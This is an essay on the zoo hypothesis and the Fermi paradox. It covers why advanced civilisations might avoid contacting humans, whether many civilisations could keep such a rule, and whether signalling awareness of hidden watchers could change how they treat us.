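# Non-interference by advanced civilisations, and whether humans could influence a superintelligence by signalling that they suspect it exists

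## The argument in outline: hidden watchers, non-interference and signals

Extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) means any intelligent beings or machines that originated beyond Earth. Nobody has found any, but some writers argue that a far more powerful intelligence may already be observing humanity under a non-interference policy, a rule against contacting or altering a weaker civilisation, either permanently or until some condition is met. If so, humans might change how it treats them by sending a message to show that they suspect it exists.

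The idea that advanced civilisations avoid interfering with humans goes back at least to 1933, when the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote that beings on other planets would not visit until the average level of human development had risen (Williams, 2026, *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*). People have suggested since the 1970s that such beings might be waiting for humans to speak first, according to *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015). Most of the subject is conjecture, and its few observations come from astronomy.

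### The Fermi paradox

The Milky Way is old enough for a spacefaring civilisation to have crossed it many times, yet astronomers have seen no other civilisation. This puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" at Los Alamos in 1950. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) gives a current version of the reasoning. The galaxy's rocky planets have an average age of about 7 billion years. If life is common, and if technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, then technological civilisations should be common too, with an average head start on us of 2.5 billion years.

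That leaves ample time for travel. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. A simple calculation in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) gives about 26 million years for one crossing, including pauses to settle planets on the way, so five billion years would allow 192 successive crossings. The speeds and pauses are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on them. *Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026), an analysis of public data by an AI model from the company Anthropic, estimates that a crossing would take under two billion years even at the speed of the Voyager probes.

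The observations on the other side vary in strength. We can be fairly certain that nobody has ever taken over Earth because, as Crawford points out, humans would not be here with their evolutionary history intact if someone had. The lack of radio signals is much weaker evidence. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, treated the possible signals as an eight-dimensional space and calculated how much of it several large searches had covered. The fraction was about the same as the volume of a large hot tub or small swimming pool divided by that of the Earth's oceans.

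Newer searches have not found a confirmed extraterrestrial signal either. Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations*, ran new software over data that the Chinese radio telescope FAST had collected on 33 planetary systems. The software flagged 139,127 detections, and after further checks one new candidate remained, a narrow, drifting tone from the direction of the star K2-155. But it appeared in only one of the telescope's two polarisation channels, and similar tones appeared near the same frequency when the telescope pointed at three other stars that day. Li and colleagues consider a human or instrumental origin more plausible than an extraterrestrial one.

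The simplest explanation for all this is that nobody is there, or at least nobody near enough to reach us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls this the "cleanest explanation" because it needs no perfect coordination or secrecy among many independent civilisations. Deliberate hiding, which John Ball named the zoo hypothesis in 1973, is one of many alternatives. Civilisations may die out too soon to meet, as *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) explores, or their technology may stay modest, as in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025). Earth may also lie in one of the large unsettled regions that *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) found in models of an otherwise settled galaxy. Crawford thinks that other civilisations are either hiding or rare, and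 leans towards rare. Claude's model gives a probability of about 2% that they are hiding and 73% that we are alone in the galaxy with nobody on the way from another. The 73% figure ranges from 13% to 94% under the assumptions behind other well-known views.

### Kinds of powerful intelligence

A watcher is any powerful intelligence that can observe us and has not revealed itself. It might be an ETI, or a probe that an ETI sent, within reach of human signals. If our world is a computer simulation, as the simulation argument holds it may be, the watcher might also be a simulator, meaning whoever runs the computation. An ETI has to pick up some physical signal, which takes years to travel between stars. A simulator could presumably inspect any part of the computation, so a person who wanted its attention would not need a transmitter.

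Other agents may be so distant that no signal can ever pass between them and us. They cannot watch us, and our messages cannot influence them. They are still relevant because of acausal reasoning, which means making choices based on how such agents reason about us or resemble us. Some of them might belong to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence.

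Whether unreachable agents give us a reason to act depends partly on which theory of rational choice is right. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best effects. A signal is then worth sending only for what it might bring about, and we cannot affect agents beyond all contact. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Treating weaker beings well could count as good news about how similar agents elsewhere behave, and that would be a reason to do it.

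A superintelligence that humans may build on Earth is a separate case. A superintelligence is a mind, biological or artificial, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a machine is not hiding and has no policy towards us yet, but people can influence it in advance through its design and the text it learns from. The forum post *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (James_Miller and avturchin, 2025) combines several of the cases by proposing a broadcast to tell ETIs that Earth may soon produce a dangerous superintelligence. James_Miller and avturchin suggest that the broadcast might also lead hidden watchers to treat us better, make simulators less inclined to switch the simulation off, and, once in the machine's training data, give the machine a reason to spare its creators. Each of these effects needs its own argument, since the audiences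 differ in what they can see and what they might want.

### Leakage, deliberate messages and signals of awareness

One way human activity reaches space is through leakage, which consists of radio and other emissions that escape into space without being meant for anyone there. For example, NASA's Deep Space Network sends commands to spacecraft from dishes in California, Spain and Australia, and the beams continue past their targets. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) examined 20 years of the network's logs and found that its transmissions had covered about 15% of the sky. The coverage was far from random, and an observer who looked while Earth and Mars were aligned from its point of view would have had a 77% chance of looking during a transmission.

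Sending deliberate messages to possible ETIs is called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) or active SETI, where SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In November 1962, operators of a planetary radar in Crimea transmitted the words "MIR", "LENIN" and "USSR" in Morse code, bouncing the signal off Venus. Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* describes this as the first deliberate, high-powered radio message to another world. Such a message reveals that its senders exist, but implies nothing about whether anyone already knows.

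A signal of awareness is a narrower category, a deliberate act that tells a possible watcher we have considered that it exists and may be observing us. The late Allen Tough led one such attempt, a website called Invitation to ETI, which asked any extraterrestrials already observing humankind to get in touch, for instance by e-mail. De Magalhães doubts that a watcher could read it, since using the internet requires a two-way connection with a computer on Earth. He would broadcast the invitation on ordinary television and radio instead. The broadcast would leave Earth exactly as leakage does, so only its content would make it a signal of awareness. A watcher who already follows our broadcasts would learn something about our thinking from it but nothing new about our location.

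### Five premises

De Magalhães comes closest to setting out the signalling argument in full. He assumes that ETIs are observing us, that they monitor our radio leakage, and that a message could influence their decisions. He also expects that contact with a civilisation intending to help would benefit us, and sooner rather than later. Stated so as to cover other watchers as well, the argument has five premises:

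1. A powerful intelligence of the relevant kind exists.
2. It can perceive us.
3. It follows a non-interference policy towards us.
4. The policy depends on something that a message could change.
5. The change would be good for us.

The large number of stars gives the first premise less support than it seems to. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) illustrate this with a toy example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Suppose that intelligent life arises at a star only if nine conditions hold, and that the probability of each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then be expected to have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it had none would be 3.7 × 10<sup>-44</sup>. Drawing the nine values at random from their ranges instead gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time,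 because a few low values make the product very small. With ranges based on their own reading of the science, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%.

The second premise is better supported, at least for nearby watchers. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a civilisation with Earth's present or imminent instruments could detect our emissions. It could detect mobile-phone networks from 4 light-years away, a little short of the nearest star beyond the Sun. It could detect the Deep Space Network from 65 light-years and planetary radar from 12,000, though neither signal has had time to travel that far. The first radio message dates from 1895, so no radio transmission has travelled more than about 130 light-years. An ETI farther away, with no probe nearer to us, could not yet have received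 a human broadcast, but it could still know that Earth bears life, since by de Magalhães's account the atmosphere has shown a distinctive sign of it for more than two billion years.

Silence fits the third premise, but it fits the absence of any such intelligence just as well. It also fits an intelligence that has noticed us and does not care. An indifferent intelligence would have no policy towards us, so there may be nothing for a message to change.

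No observation bears directly on the last two premises. If a watcher's rule is unconditional, a message changes nothing. If the rule depends on our reaching some level of technology or conduct, a watcher could check that for itself, so it is unclear what a message would add. De Magalhães allows that issuing an invitation might be the milestone watchers are waiting for, but also that they might find our values and social structure unfit for any communication. As for benefit, he thinks a civilisation that could have destroyed us but has not is probably inclined to cooperate, which is a reasonable guess about minds of which nobody has seen an example.

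The argument works only if all five premises are true, and the probability of that falls quickly as premises are added, even when no single premise looks very unlikely. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Premise | Chance, if the premises above it hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence exists | 10% | 10% |
| It can perceive us | 50% | 5% |
| It follows a non-interference policy | 50% | 2.5% |
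| A message could change what the policy depends on | 20% | 0.5% |
| The change would be good for us | 50% | 0.25% |

The result is one chance in 400. In symbols, with the bar standing for "given":

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Each factor must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. On these numbers, the overall probability that a powerful intelligence perceives us is 5%, which already includes the doubt about whether it exists. Multiplying five such overall probabilities, in effect the last column of the table, would count that doubt five times and give about one chance in 640 million. Each kind of watcher also needs its own chain of estimates. For a simulator, the second factor might be close to 100%, while the first would rest on considerations unrelated to the age of planets.

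Evidence can also move the factors in opposite directions. Silence makes it more likely that a civilisation already here is hiding, but less likely that there is one here at all. In Claude's model, the chance that someone had settled the galaxy in plain view was 36% before any evidence. The observations cut this to under 1% and raised the probabilities of the other explanations roughly in proportion to their starting values. The chance of a hidden civilisation rose from 1% to 2%, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rose from 47% to 73%.

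## Why a powerful civilisation might choose not to interfere

The third premise of the signalling argument is that a watcher follows a non-interference policy towards us. How likely that is depends partly on what the watcher would gain. Writers have proposed several motives, which lead to different rules: silence forever, silence until the weaker civilisation reaches some threshold, or silence with exceptions. These motives are all guesses about minds that may not exist, though a few follow fairly closely from stated assumptions.

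### Studying an undisturbed subject

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), John Ball proposed that extraterrestrial intelligences have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo, contrary to the popular idea that they are trying to talk to us. *The Laboratory Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes his reasoning, which starts from human history. Civilisations with better technology have tended to destroy, tame or absorb those that fell behind, so the most advanced civilisations should by now be in control of the universe. Yet even humans keep nature reserves and leave some isolated peoples alone, and beings millions of years ahead of us might do the same.

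In a perfect zoo the animals would not know that they had keepers, so the keepers must stay permanently silent. Ball accepted the awkward consequence that we shall never find them, since they do not want us to and have the technology to prevent it. Finding them could therefore refute his hypothesis, but no observation could confirm it. Ball also considered looser rules, some of which, according to Sobkowicz (2012) in *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?*, let a few alien scientists study us discreetly or even dabble in our affairs now and then. The watchers gain knowledge under both the strict rule and the looser ones.

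Ball added a laboratory version, in which we are part of an experiment. He called it "morbid and grotesque" and placed it outside science because it makes no predictions. It would also be worse for us than a reserve, because an experimenter may change the conditions or end the experiment whenever that would be informative, whereas the keeper of a reserve wants the animals to survive.

Martyn Fogg proposed the interdict hypothesis in 1987. *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (Lane, 2025) summarises it as the claim that species more advanced than ours value information above all else, and that Earth has plenty of it. If they revealed themselves, we would begin to develop in their direction and they would have less to learn from us. *The Prime Directive* (Michaud, 2015) reports a similar point from the astronomer Robert Rood, that new ideas are the only thing we could offer such beings and that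 their intervention would stop our development. On this reasoning, they would stay silent for as long as we had something original to contribute, which might be forever.

Lane argues that even a very advanced civilisation could not work out in detail what we will do without watching us, because living worlds have long, complicated histories and theory predicts them much less well than it predicts stars. That is plausible for biology and culture, but it does not establish that every advanced species values information above all else.

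### Protecting a young culture and its free will

A second motive is concern for the weaker party. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), as Michaud recounts, superior beings hide from "pre-utopian" peoples to protect their independence of mind. The television series *Star Trek* later made a similar rule famous as the Prime Directive.

In "An Open Letter to Alien Lurkers", which Invitation to ETI's *Articles for Further Study* lists under 1999, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin gave eleven reasons why aliens watching us might stay silent. Centauri Dreams' *If the Phone Doesn’t Ring, It’s Me* (2008) describes several of them. The aliens' probe may be damaged. They may be waiting for us to pass a milestone, or find us too weird to work with. The universe may contain machines that destroy rising civilisations. Or they may be staying silent out of mercy, because contact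 could erode our sense of free will or our belief that we have a high culture. Brin grants that weaker human cultures have often suffered from first contact, but he asks the aliens whether they are sure that we are so fragile, and whether mercy might be a rationalisation of a decision they made for other reasons.

A merciful watcher gains nothing material from non-interference, and would normally end it at a threshold, when the young culture could cope with learning that the watcher exists. Brin discussed such a rule in a 1983 paper, "The Great Silence". In one variant, according to Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), the watchers wait until a species is mature enough to join a galactic club. Nobody knows where the threshold would lie. A blog post about a probe that waits near an inhabited planet, stevewatson.info's *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker* (2026), suggests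 that silence becomes pointless once the inhabitants search for other civilisations themselves. Humans have done that since 1960, so if the post is right about the threshold, any merciful watcher near Earth should already have revealed itself.

The evidence that contact does harm is also less clear than it looks. As the stevewatson.info post points out, the harm in the familiar cases came from conquest, competition for resources and imposed religion, and a probe that only talks would do none of this. The post gives gentler precedents, such as the translation of Greek learning into Arabic and the spread of Buddhism to China. Some Chinese scholars thought Buddhism harmful, but whether they were right is debatable. These examples weaken the case for total silence only slightly, because the cultures involved were all human and at roughly comparable levels of development, whereas a watcher might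 be millions of years ahead.

A powerful civilisation might have strong preferences about our future and the ability to enforce them, yet hold back out of respect for our free will. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees this choice, but might decline because doing so would be overbearing or disrespect the child's autonomy. Bostrom compares this with theological views on which God refrains from intervening so that humans can exercise free will, and notes that such a constraint might lapse at a later stage.

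The example supports a rule against controlling others, which is narrower than a rule against contacting them. Parents who refuse the serum still talk to their child, and may even mention the farm. The example would justify silence only if a superintelligence could not talk to us without in effect deciding for us. That may be true of a mind that can predict how we would respond to every sentence. But if the superintelligence can choose its words so as to leave us free, respect for autonomy allows a good deal of conversation.

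The stevewatson.info post answers the worry about self-determination by arguing that a culture that does not want outside influence could also refuse to reply. But refusing would not undo the discovery that somebody had made contact. The post also points out that the culture might decide years later that it had been in no position to judge what it was agreeing to. A cautious watcher would therefore study us for a long time before making contact, though this alone would not justify waiting forever.

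### Preserving diversity

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, set out in 2012, proposes that advanced civilisations turn inward, to ever smaller and denser forms of computation, and end in conditions resembling a black hole, where they may eventually merge with others. Until then, two-way conversation across interstellar distances is too slow to be of much use. One-way messages would make the recipients more like the senders, so the civilisations would have less to offer each other when they finally met. Smart suggests that advanced civilisations might therefore adopt an ethical ban on sending messages or probes to a younger civilisation until it makes the same transition.

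Nobody has observed a civilisation doing this, and the black-hole destination is among the most speculative ideas in the subject, but the value of variety does not depend on it. Lane points out that Indigenous societies often know things that societies with more advanced technology do not, because they live in different environments. He also cites Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his socks and coat. On a planet without hooked seeds, the idea might never have occurred to anyone.

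A watcher that wanted variety would have a reason to interfere sometimes. If a civilisation dies out, its contribution to that variety is lost, so preventing its extinction might be worth some contamination of its culture. But the watcher would have no particular reason to prevent suffering that left the culture intact.

### Fear of being noticed

The motives described so far involve some interest in leaving us as we are. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent offers an explanation of silence that does not require anyone to care about us. He notes that habitable planets are probably far apart and hard to identify unless their inhabitants reveal themselves. If species compete for such planets, the best way to avoid losing may be to stay hidden.

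The danger of attracting a stronger rival could lead to silence in two ways. First, a thoughtful species might choose to at least wait and observe for a long time, because even a small chance of attracting a rival that could wipe it out might outweigh the benefits of contact. Second, natural selection could favour silence. If conspicuous species tend to be wiped out, the survivors will mostly be inconspicuous, including some that never considered the danger and lacked the ability or interest to advertise themselves.

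Kent acknowledges that an attacker risks giving itself away, since other observers might notice that a conspicuous civilisation had suddenly gone quiet. If this risk deters every attacker, noisy civilisations are safe and there is no selection against them, as his idea requires. He concludes that, most likely, some species attack, some watch for attackers and some hide. Selection would then reduce the number of conspicuous civilisations without eliminating them, though Kent admits that even this may not be the most likely outcome.

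A powerful civilisation might not interfere because it is hiding for safety, perhaps permanently, from everybody and not just from weaker civilisations. But a noisy neighbour may attract predators to the area, so even a species that would prefer to hide might decide that destroying the neighbour was safer.

### Concealment for security

Lane starts from the idea that almost any rational agent would want to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. An advanced civilisation could make most physical goods at home more easily than it could ship them between stars. The resource worth seeking elsewhere is therefore information, some valuable for its own sake and some about possible threats. Lane suggests that the civilisation would send out probes that build copies of themselves from local materials.

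Such a probe would have several reasons to hide. If we knew about it, we might interfere with it, demand information in return or learn from its technology. We might also prepare a defence, or broadcast its makers' location to somebody more dangerous. Our culture would become less original and so less worth studying, as in the interdict hypothesis. The probe would keep collecting information until the danger we posed exceeded the value of what it was learning, and would then "terminate" us. Lane uses this word to mean whatever action would remove the threat, which might or might not be extinction.

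As in the merciful version, the watcher stays silent until we reach a threshold, but it then attacks instead of offering an invitation. A probe might also let us see it before then to test our defences. De Magalhães's reason for optimism, that a civilisation able to destroy us has not done so, is much weaker here. Lane's watcher would have spared us so far because we are still harmless and interesting.

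As Lane notes, our survival is evidence against a more ruthless policy. A civilisation that cared only about its own safety could have sent probes to destroy every promising planet long ago, and Earth has never been hidden. But our survival is just as likely if there are no probes, so it doesn't favour Lane's hypothesis over an empty galaxy.

A civilisation might also hold back both to protect us and to protect itself. The aerospace engineer Kelvin Long argues that just seeing an alien machine could set off research that changed a society, so watchers would keep their distance to avoid changing ours. They would also not want to speed up our development if they thought we were hostile. Long expects their interest to peak when we become able to send probes to other stars. A one-tonne probe travelling at 5% of the speed of light would carry about 1,100 times the energy of the first nuclear test,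 and a civilisation at its destination could not be sure that it was a scientific mission. Long suggests that at that point the watchers would either greet us or confine us to the Solar System.

A civilisation that hid to protect us would look the same from Earth as one that hid to spy on us, because both succeed only if we see nothing. Yet the two would react very differently to a message. Even a civilisation with the kindest motives might share the galaxy with others that did not follow its rule of non-interference.

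### A no-contact rule in Peru

Humans have tried to follow rules of this kind. Michaud, a former member of the US Foreign Service, gives the example of Peru, whose government had a policy of avoiding contact with isolated tribes and keeping intruders out of their reserves. By 2015 people had often seen members of one tribe, the Mashco Piro, near a river in the Amazon, and tour operators were selling tickets for "human safaris". Some of the tribe waited on the bank where passers-by could see them, and one anthropologist thought they were deliberately seeking contact. Others shot arrows at Peruvians, and a raid on a village for supplies killed two people.

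The government responded by planning for "controlled contact". It would increase patrols, discourage raids and train local people to stay away unless the tribe made the first move. Officials would make contact only if the tribespeople seemed willing to talk. Two anthropologists had argued in *Science* that well-designed contact could be quite safe, and another group accused them of promoting a dangerous and misleading idea.

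So the rule became conditional once the people it protected began to act for themselves. Their wishes were still unclear, because different members of the tribe were doing different things. A watcher that respected our wishes would have the same trouble with humanity, because some people broadcast to the stars and others want them to stop. The stevewatson.info post proposes that a probe receiving contradictory answers should leave things as they are until a consensus develops, which could take a very long time.

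The comparison is limited because the Mashco Piro could see that other people existed, and because a Peruvian visitor might infect them with a deadly disease, a risk that a radio message would not pose. Still, Peru shows that a government can sincerely adopt a protective rule and find it hard to keep, even with only one small group to protect.

### Are these human motives?

Michaud thinks guilt over Western colonialism has driven much of the debate about non-interference. If so, writers may be attributing to ETIs a policy they wish their own ancestors had followed. Brin (2009), in *The Dangers of First Contact*, asks whether confidence in kindly aliens reflects the wishes of a narrow group from a particular culture and era. He would find alien altruism easier to believe in if altruism were more common in nature on Earth. Lane borrows the term "mirror image fallacy" from intelligence analysis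 to describe the mistake of assuming that a foreign mind shares one's own values.

Lane responds by relying only on goals that are useful for almost any purpose. A civilisation that wants to compose music and one that wants to count stars both need information and need to survive. Kent similarly appeals to evolution. Alien psychology may be unrecognisable to us, but any species that controls significant resources has probably kept a strong urge to live and multiply.

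This reply supports the selfish motives much more strongly than the kind ones. Nearly every agent benefits from self-preservation, but respecting a weaker culture's autonomy is useful only to agents that already value it or need a good reputation with others who do. Kent says that cooperation might be the better survival strategy and be enforced by common consent, but he presents this as a hope.

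The selfish motives also involve projection. Lane supports the security argument with Sun Tzu's advice on spying and with Dick Cheney's view that the United States had to treat even a 1% chance of al-Qaeda's getting help with a nuclear weapon as a certainty, but both men were thinking about human enemies. Getting from "it wants to survive" to "it spies on us and may attack" also requires assuming that the civilisation acts as a single agent, considers us a potential threat and has little to gain from cooperation. An agent that wanted to survive could conclude that the easiest way to do so was to ignore us.

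The objection that these motives are human ones projected onto other civilisations also does not refute any of them. Humans are the only technological species anyone has examined, and we sometimes protect weaker cultures, which is weak evidence that other species might too. The objection would be much stronger against a claim that all of them must.

### The bystander objection

A watcher in the fourteenth century would have seen the Black Death kill perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. If it could have stopped the plague without giving up much and chose not to, it needs a justification, as would a person who watched a child drown in a shallow pond. The stevewatson.info post restates this without relying on human ethics. If a watcher could prevent a harm only by giving up something else, and lets the harm happen, then it prefers that other thing to preventing the harm, and we would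 want to know what the other thing was.

The post suggests three reasons. Intervention would push us towards the watchers' way of life and so narrow the range of forms cultures can take. It would also spoil their observations of how a culture develops by itself. And a culture rescued from its own failings might keep those failings, and later fail anyway or endanger its neighbours. Acting on the first two reasons would mean letting us suffer so that somebody else could learn, which we would not accept from a human researcher. The third might apply to wars, but hardly to a plague whose victims did not know what bacteria were.

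A better defence is that interference often has bad consequences that nobody foresees, and that people who expect rescue may stop solving their own problems. This is a serious reason for a general rule against running other people's affairs, but it is less convincing when the help could be secret. A watcher with sufficiently advanced technology could have made the plague bacterium slightly less deadly without anyone knowing there was help to depend on. Perhaps watchers do give this kind of help and we cannot detect it, but then they make exceptions to their policy of non-interference, and a defence of that policy has to explain why they did not make one for the Black Death.

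The objection is partly moral and partly about evidence, much like the problem of evil in theology. The more suffering a watcher could easily have prevented, the less likely it is that a kind and capable watcher has been here all along. History gives us no comparable reason to doubt the presence of a watcher that is hiding for its own safety or regards us as an experiment.

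## Whether many civilisations could keep the same rule

The zoo hypothesis has a coordination problem if several civilisations can reach us. One civilisation might leave us alone to study us, or out of mercy or fear, but all the others would have to leave us alone too, because a single message or spacecraft would end the silence.

### The single-defector problem

Suppose that N civilisations could contact Earth, and that each independently has a probability q of following the rule for as long as it is able to break it. The probability that all of them comply is q multiplied by itself N times:

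P(silence) = q<sup>N</sup>

| Chance that each one complies | 10 civilisations | 100 civilisations | 1,000 civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For an even chance of silence from 1,000 civilisations, each would have to be 99.93% reliable.

It is unclear whether N should count only the civilisations that exist now or all that have ever existed. Only civilisations that exist at the right time can send us a message, but a visitor from the distant past might have left traces, or taken over the planet. Crawford uses the Drake equation as an example, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying a series of rates and fractions. On the most optimistic values, one new civilisation arises in the galaxy every year. If each lasted 1,000 years, only about 1,000 would exist now, but about 10 billion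 would have existed at some time. For an even chance that none of the 10 billion ever broke the rule, each could have only about one chance in 14 billion of breaking it.

A civilisation may also contain many people who can act independently. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) points out that a very small number of individuals could launch a fleet of self-replicating probes once technology is good enough. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* (2022) criticises explanations of the silence that treat each civilisation as a unified rational actor. If any group with a large transmitter can break the rule, N is much larger than the number of civilisations.

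The weak point of the calculation is the word "independently". Suppose there is a probability r that some common cause makes everyone comply, and that otherwise they decide separately. Then

P(silence) = r + (1 − r) × q<sup>N</sup>

With 1,000 civilisations that are each 99% reliable, the second term is negligible, so the answer is r. In a crowded galaxy, then, the hypothesis depends almost entirely on whether there is a common cause. That cause might be a founder that taught everyone else, an enforcer, or similar reasoning by minds that have never been in contact.

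### A founding civilisation

Ronald Bracewell suggested that the first advanced civilisation might pre-empt the galaxy and set the rules for those that came later. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, used simulations to examine how long such a civilisation might have had the galaxy to itself. He drew the civilisations' arrival times from a bell curve, counting a civilisation as having arrived when it could first receive interstellar messages. Few civilisations fall in the early tail of the curve, so the gap between the first and the second can be long, up to 300 million years in Hair's simulations. A gap of that length would give the first civilisation time to spread and already be there when each of the others appeared.

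Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that Hair had left out distance. Later gaps are much shorter than the first, and no influence travels faster than light. If a civilisation arises 50,000 light-years from its predecessor and only 10,000 years after it, the newcomer will have had 40,000 years to form its own customs before it hears anything. Forgan expressed this as a quantity H for each pair of successive civilisations:

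H = (cT)<sup>2</sup> − D<sup>2</sup>

Here T is the time between their arrivals, D is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilisation can reach the later one before the later one can listen, and the two are causally connected. If H is negative, the link is broken. Forgan called the sequence of links the "chain of culture" and asked whether it could stay intact from the first civilisation to the last.

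Forgan tested this with two models. The simpler one placed 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilisations at random on a flat ring around the galactic centre, between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years out, and ran 10,000 times for each of five sets of parameters. H moved back and forth across zero, and the chain broke repeatedly. The more detailed model simulated the formation of stars, planets and life, with 30 runs under strict conditions for complex life and 30 under looser ones. The chain broke at least once in every strict run, and H was usually negative in the looser runs. He concluded that a single culture would rarely dominate the whole galaxy, although several might each dominate part of it.

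The results of the simple model are hard to reconcile with its parameters. Light crosses the entire ring in less than 60,000 years, whereas 100 civilisations spread over several billion years would typically arise tens of millions of years apart. Nearly all of them could therefore signal to their successors in time. With the widest spread of arrival times that Forgan used, the expected number of broken links is less than 0.1 for 100 civilisations, about 6 for 1,000 and about 600 for 10,000. Forgan also measures distances in kiloparsecs (one is about 3,260 light-years) and converts an H of about 2,000 into a head start of 50 million years, when it should be about 150,000 years. There may be an error in the units. His principle is still correct, but it threatens a founder's influence mainly in a crowded galaxy.

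Forgan acknowledges that a broken link might not matter if an older civilisation were still around to repair it. He considers this a weak defence because it requires a civilisation that arose early and survived for an extremely long time.

### One club or several cliques

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) counted how many separate cultures would form, which Forgan's first study had not done. It used a new model that placed civilisations in a thicker ring, between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre. Each civilisation's arrival time and lifetime were drawn from bell curves. Two civilisations were connected if they passed the same test as before and could also communicate before either died out.

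The program sorted the civilisations by arrival time and made the first one the leader of a group. Every civilisation connected to that leader joined the group. The earliest of those left over then led a second group, and so on until every civilisation was in a group. A single group counted as a "Galactic Club", and more than one as "Galactic Cliques". Forgan varied the number of civilisations, the spread of their arrival times, and the mean and spread of their lifetimes, and ran each combination 30 times.

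Limiting civilisations' lifetimes changed the results. Hair's argument relied on a long gap after the first civilisation, but if civilisations die, a long gap means that the first is gone before it can influence later ones. With a mean lifetime of 100,000 years and arrival times spread over 100 million years (one standard deviation), every civilisation formed its own group until the population passed about 300. With a spread of only 1 million years and more than 1,000 civilisations, the average number of groups fell to about three. This number varied by about one between runs, so a single group was possible but not typical.

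Forgan then fixed the population at 500 and varied the lifetimes. A single club formed only if the mean lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. In the paper's summary, Forgan sets stricter conditions, requiring a relatively large number of civilisations, a mean lifetime of several million years and arrivals no more than a few million years apart. In the conclusion, the required lifetime is much longer than 1 million years. These thresholds do not agree, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

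The requirement for closely spaced arrivals is harder to meet. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, and nothing obvious would make hundreds of civilisations appear across it within a few million years. A burst of radiation that sterilised many planets could make life start over on all of them at the same time, but Forgan notes that a gamma-ray burst would reach only a few thousand parsecs, a fraction of the region in his model.

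He also found that an exceptionally long-lived early civilisation did not unite the galaxy, which seems to contradict the exception he had allowed in 2011. But he tested this by giving civilisations a short average lifetime with a wide spread, which doesn't guarantee that the earliest one lasts long. Under the model's rule, a civilisation that arose 70,000 years before all the others and never died would be connected to every one of them.

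Connected civilisations may still disagree. A newcomer might hear the founder's rule and reject it, while cliques that began separately might meet and negotiate a common one. Forgan says his model cannot predict such politics. He thinks that if the zoo hypothesis is true, the rule was most likely imposed by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of many civilisations. Even if Earth lies inside the territory of a clique that forbids contact, members of a neighbouring clique could ignore the prohibition.

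Teaching is also hard to defend as the common cause, because a strict rule of silence forbids the signals that would spread it. In Forgan's model, a newcomer adopts the common culture because signals are already arriving when it builds its first receiver. Humans have had radio telescopes for decades and have detected no such signals, so if a club exists, we are forming our own customs without it. A founder could avoid this problem by contacting each newcomer at some threshold, before the newcomer could contact others. It would then have to contact humans soon, because we have already begun transmitting.

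### Enforcement by probes or a single superintelligence

A rule that nobody teaches might still hold if somebody enforces it, but the enforcers could not rely on pursuit. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) examines whether predatory probes could keep other probes in check, and argues that one probe cannot easily chase down another between the stars. If self-copying probes spread outwards from their home world and predators appear on its eastern side, the predators will never catch the probes travelling west.

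Guards already stationed at each inhabited planet would do better, since they could wait for visitors to arrive. They would need to be in place before anyone else arrived, which again favours a very early founder. They could not turn back radio messages as they could spacecraft. They might jam a message, but only if they could detect it and hide the jamming from us.

Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) describes two other objections, from the novelist James Cambias. The first is that the keepers of a reserve have to tell other civilisations to stay out, and shooting at approaching starships is a clumsy and dangerous way to do it. The second is that a civilisation able to run such a reserve would give off heat and radiation that the reserve's inhabitants could detect. This objection is stronger, because a warning could travel in a narrow beam that never crosses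 Earth, while waste heat is much harder to conceal.

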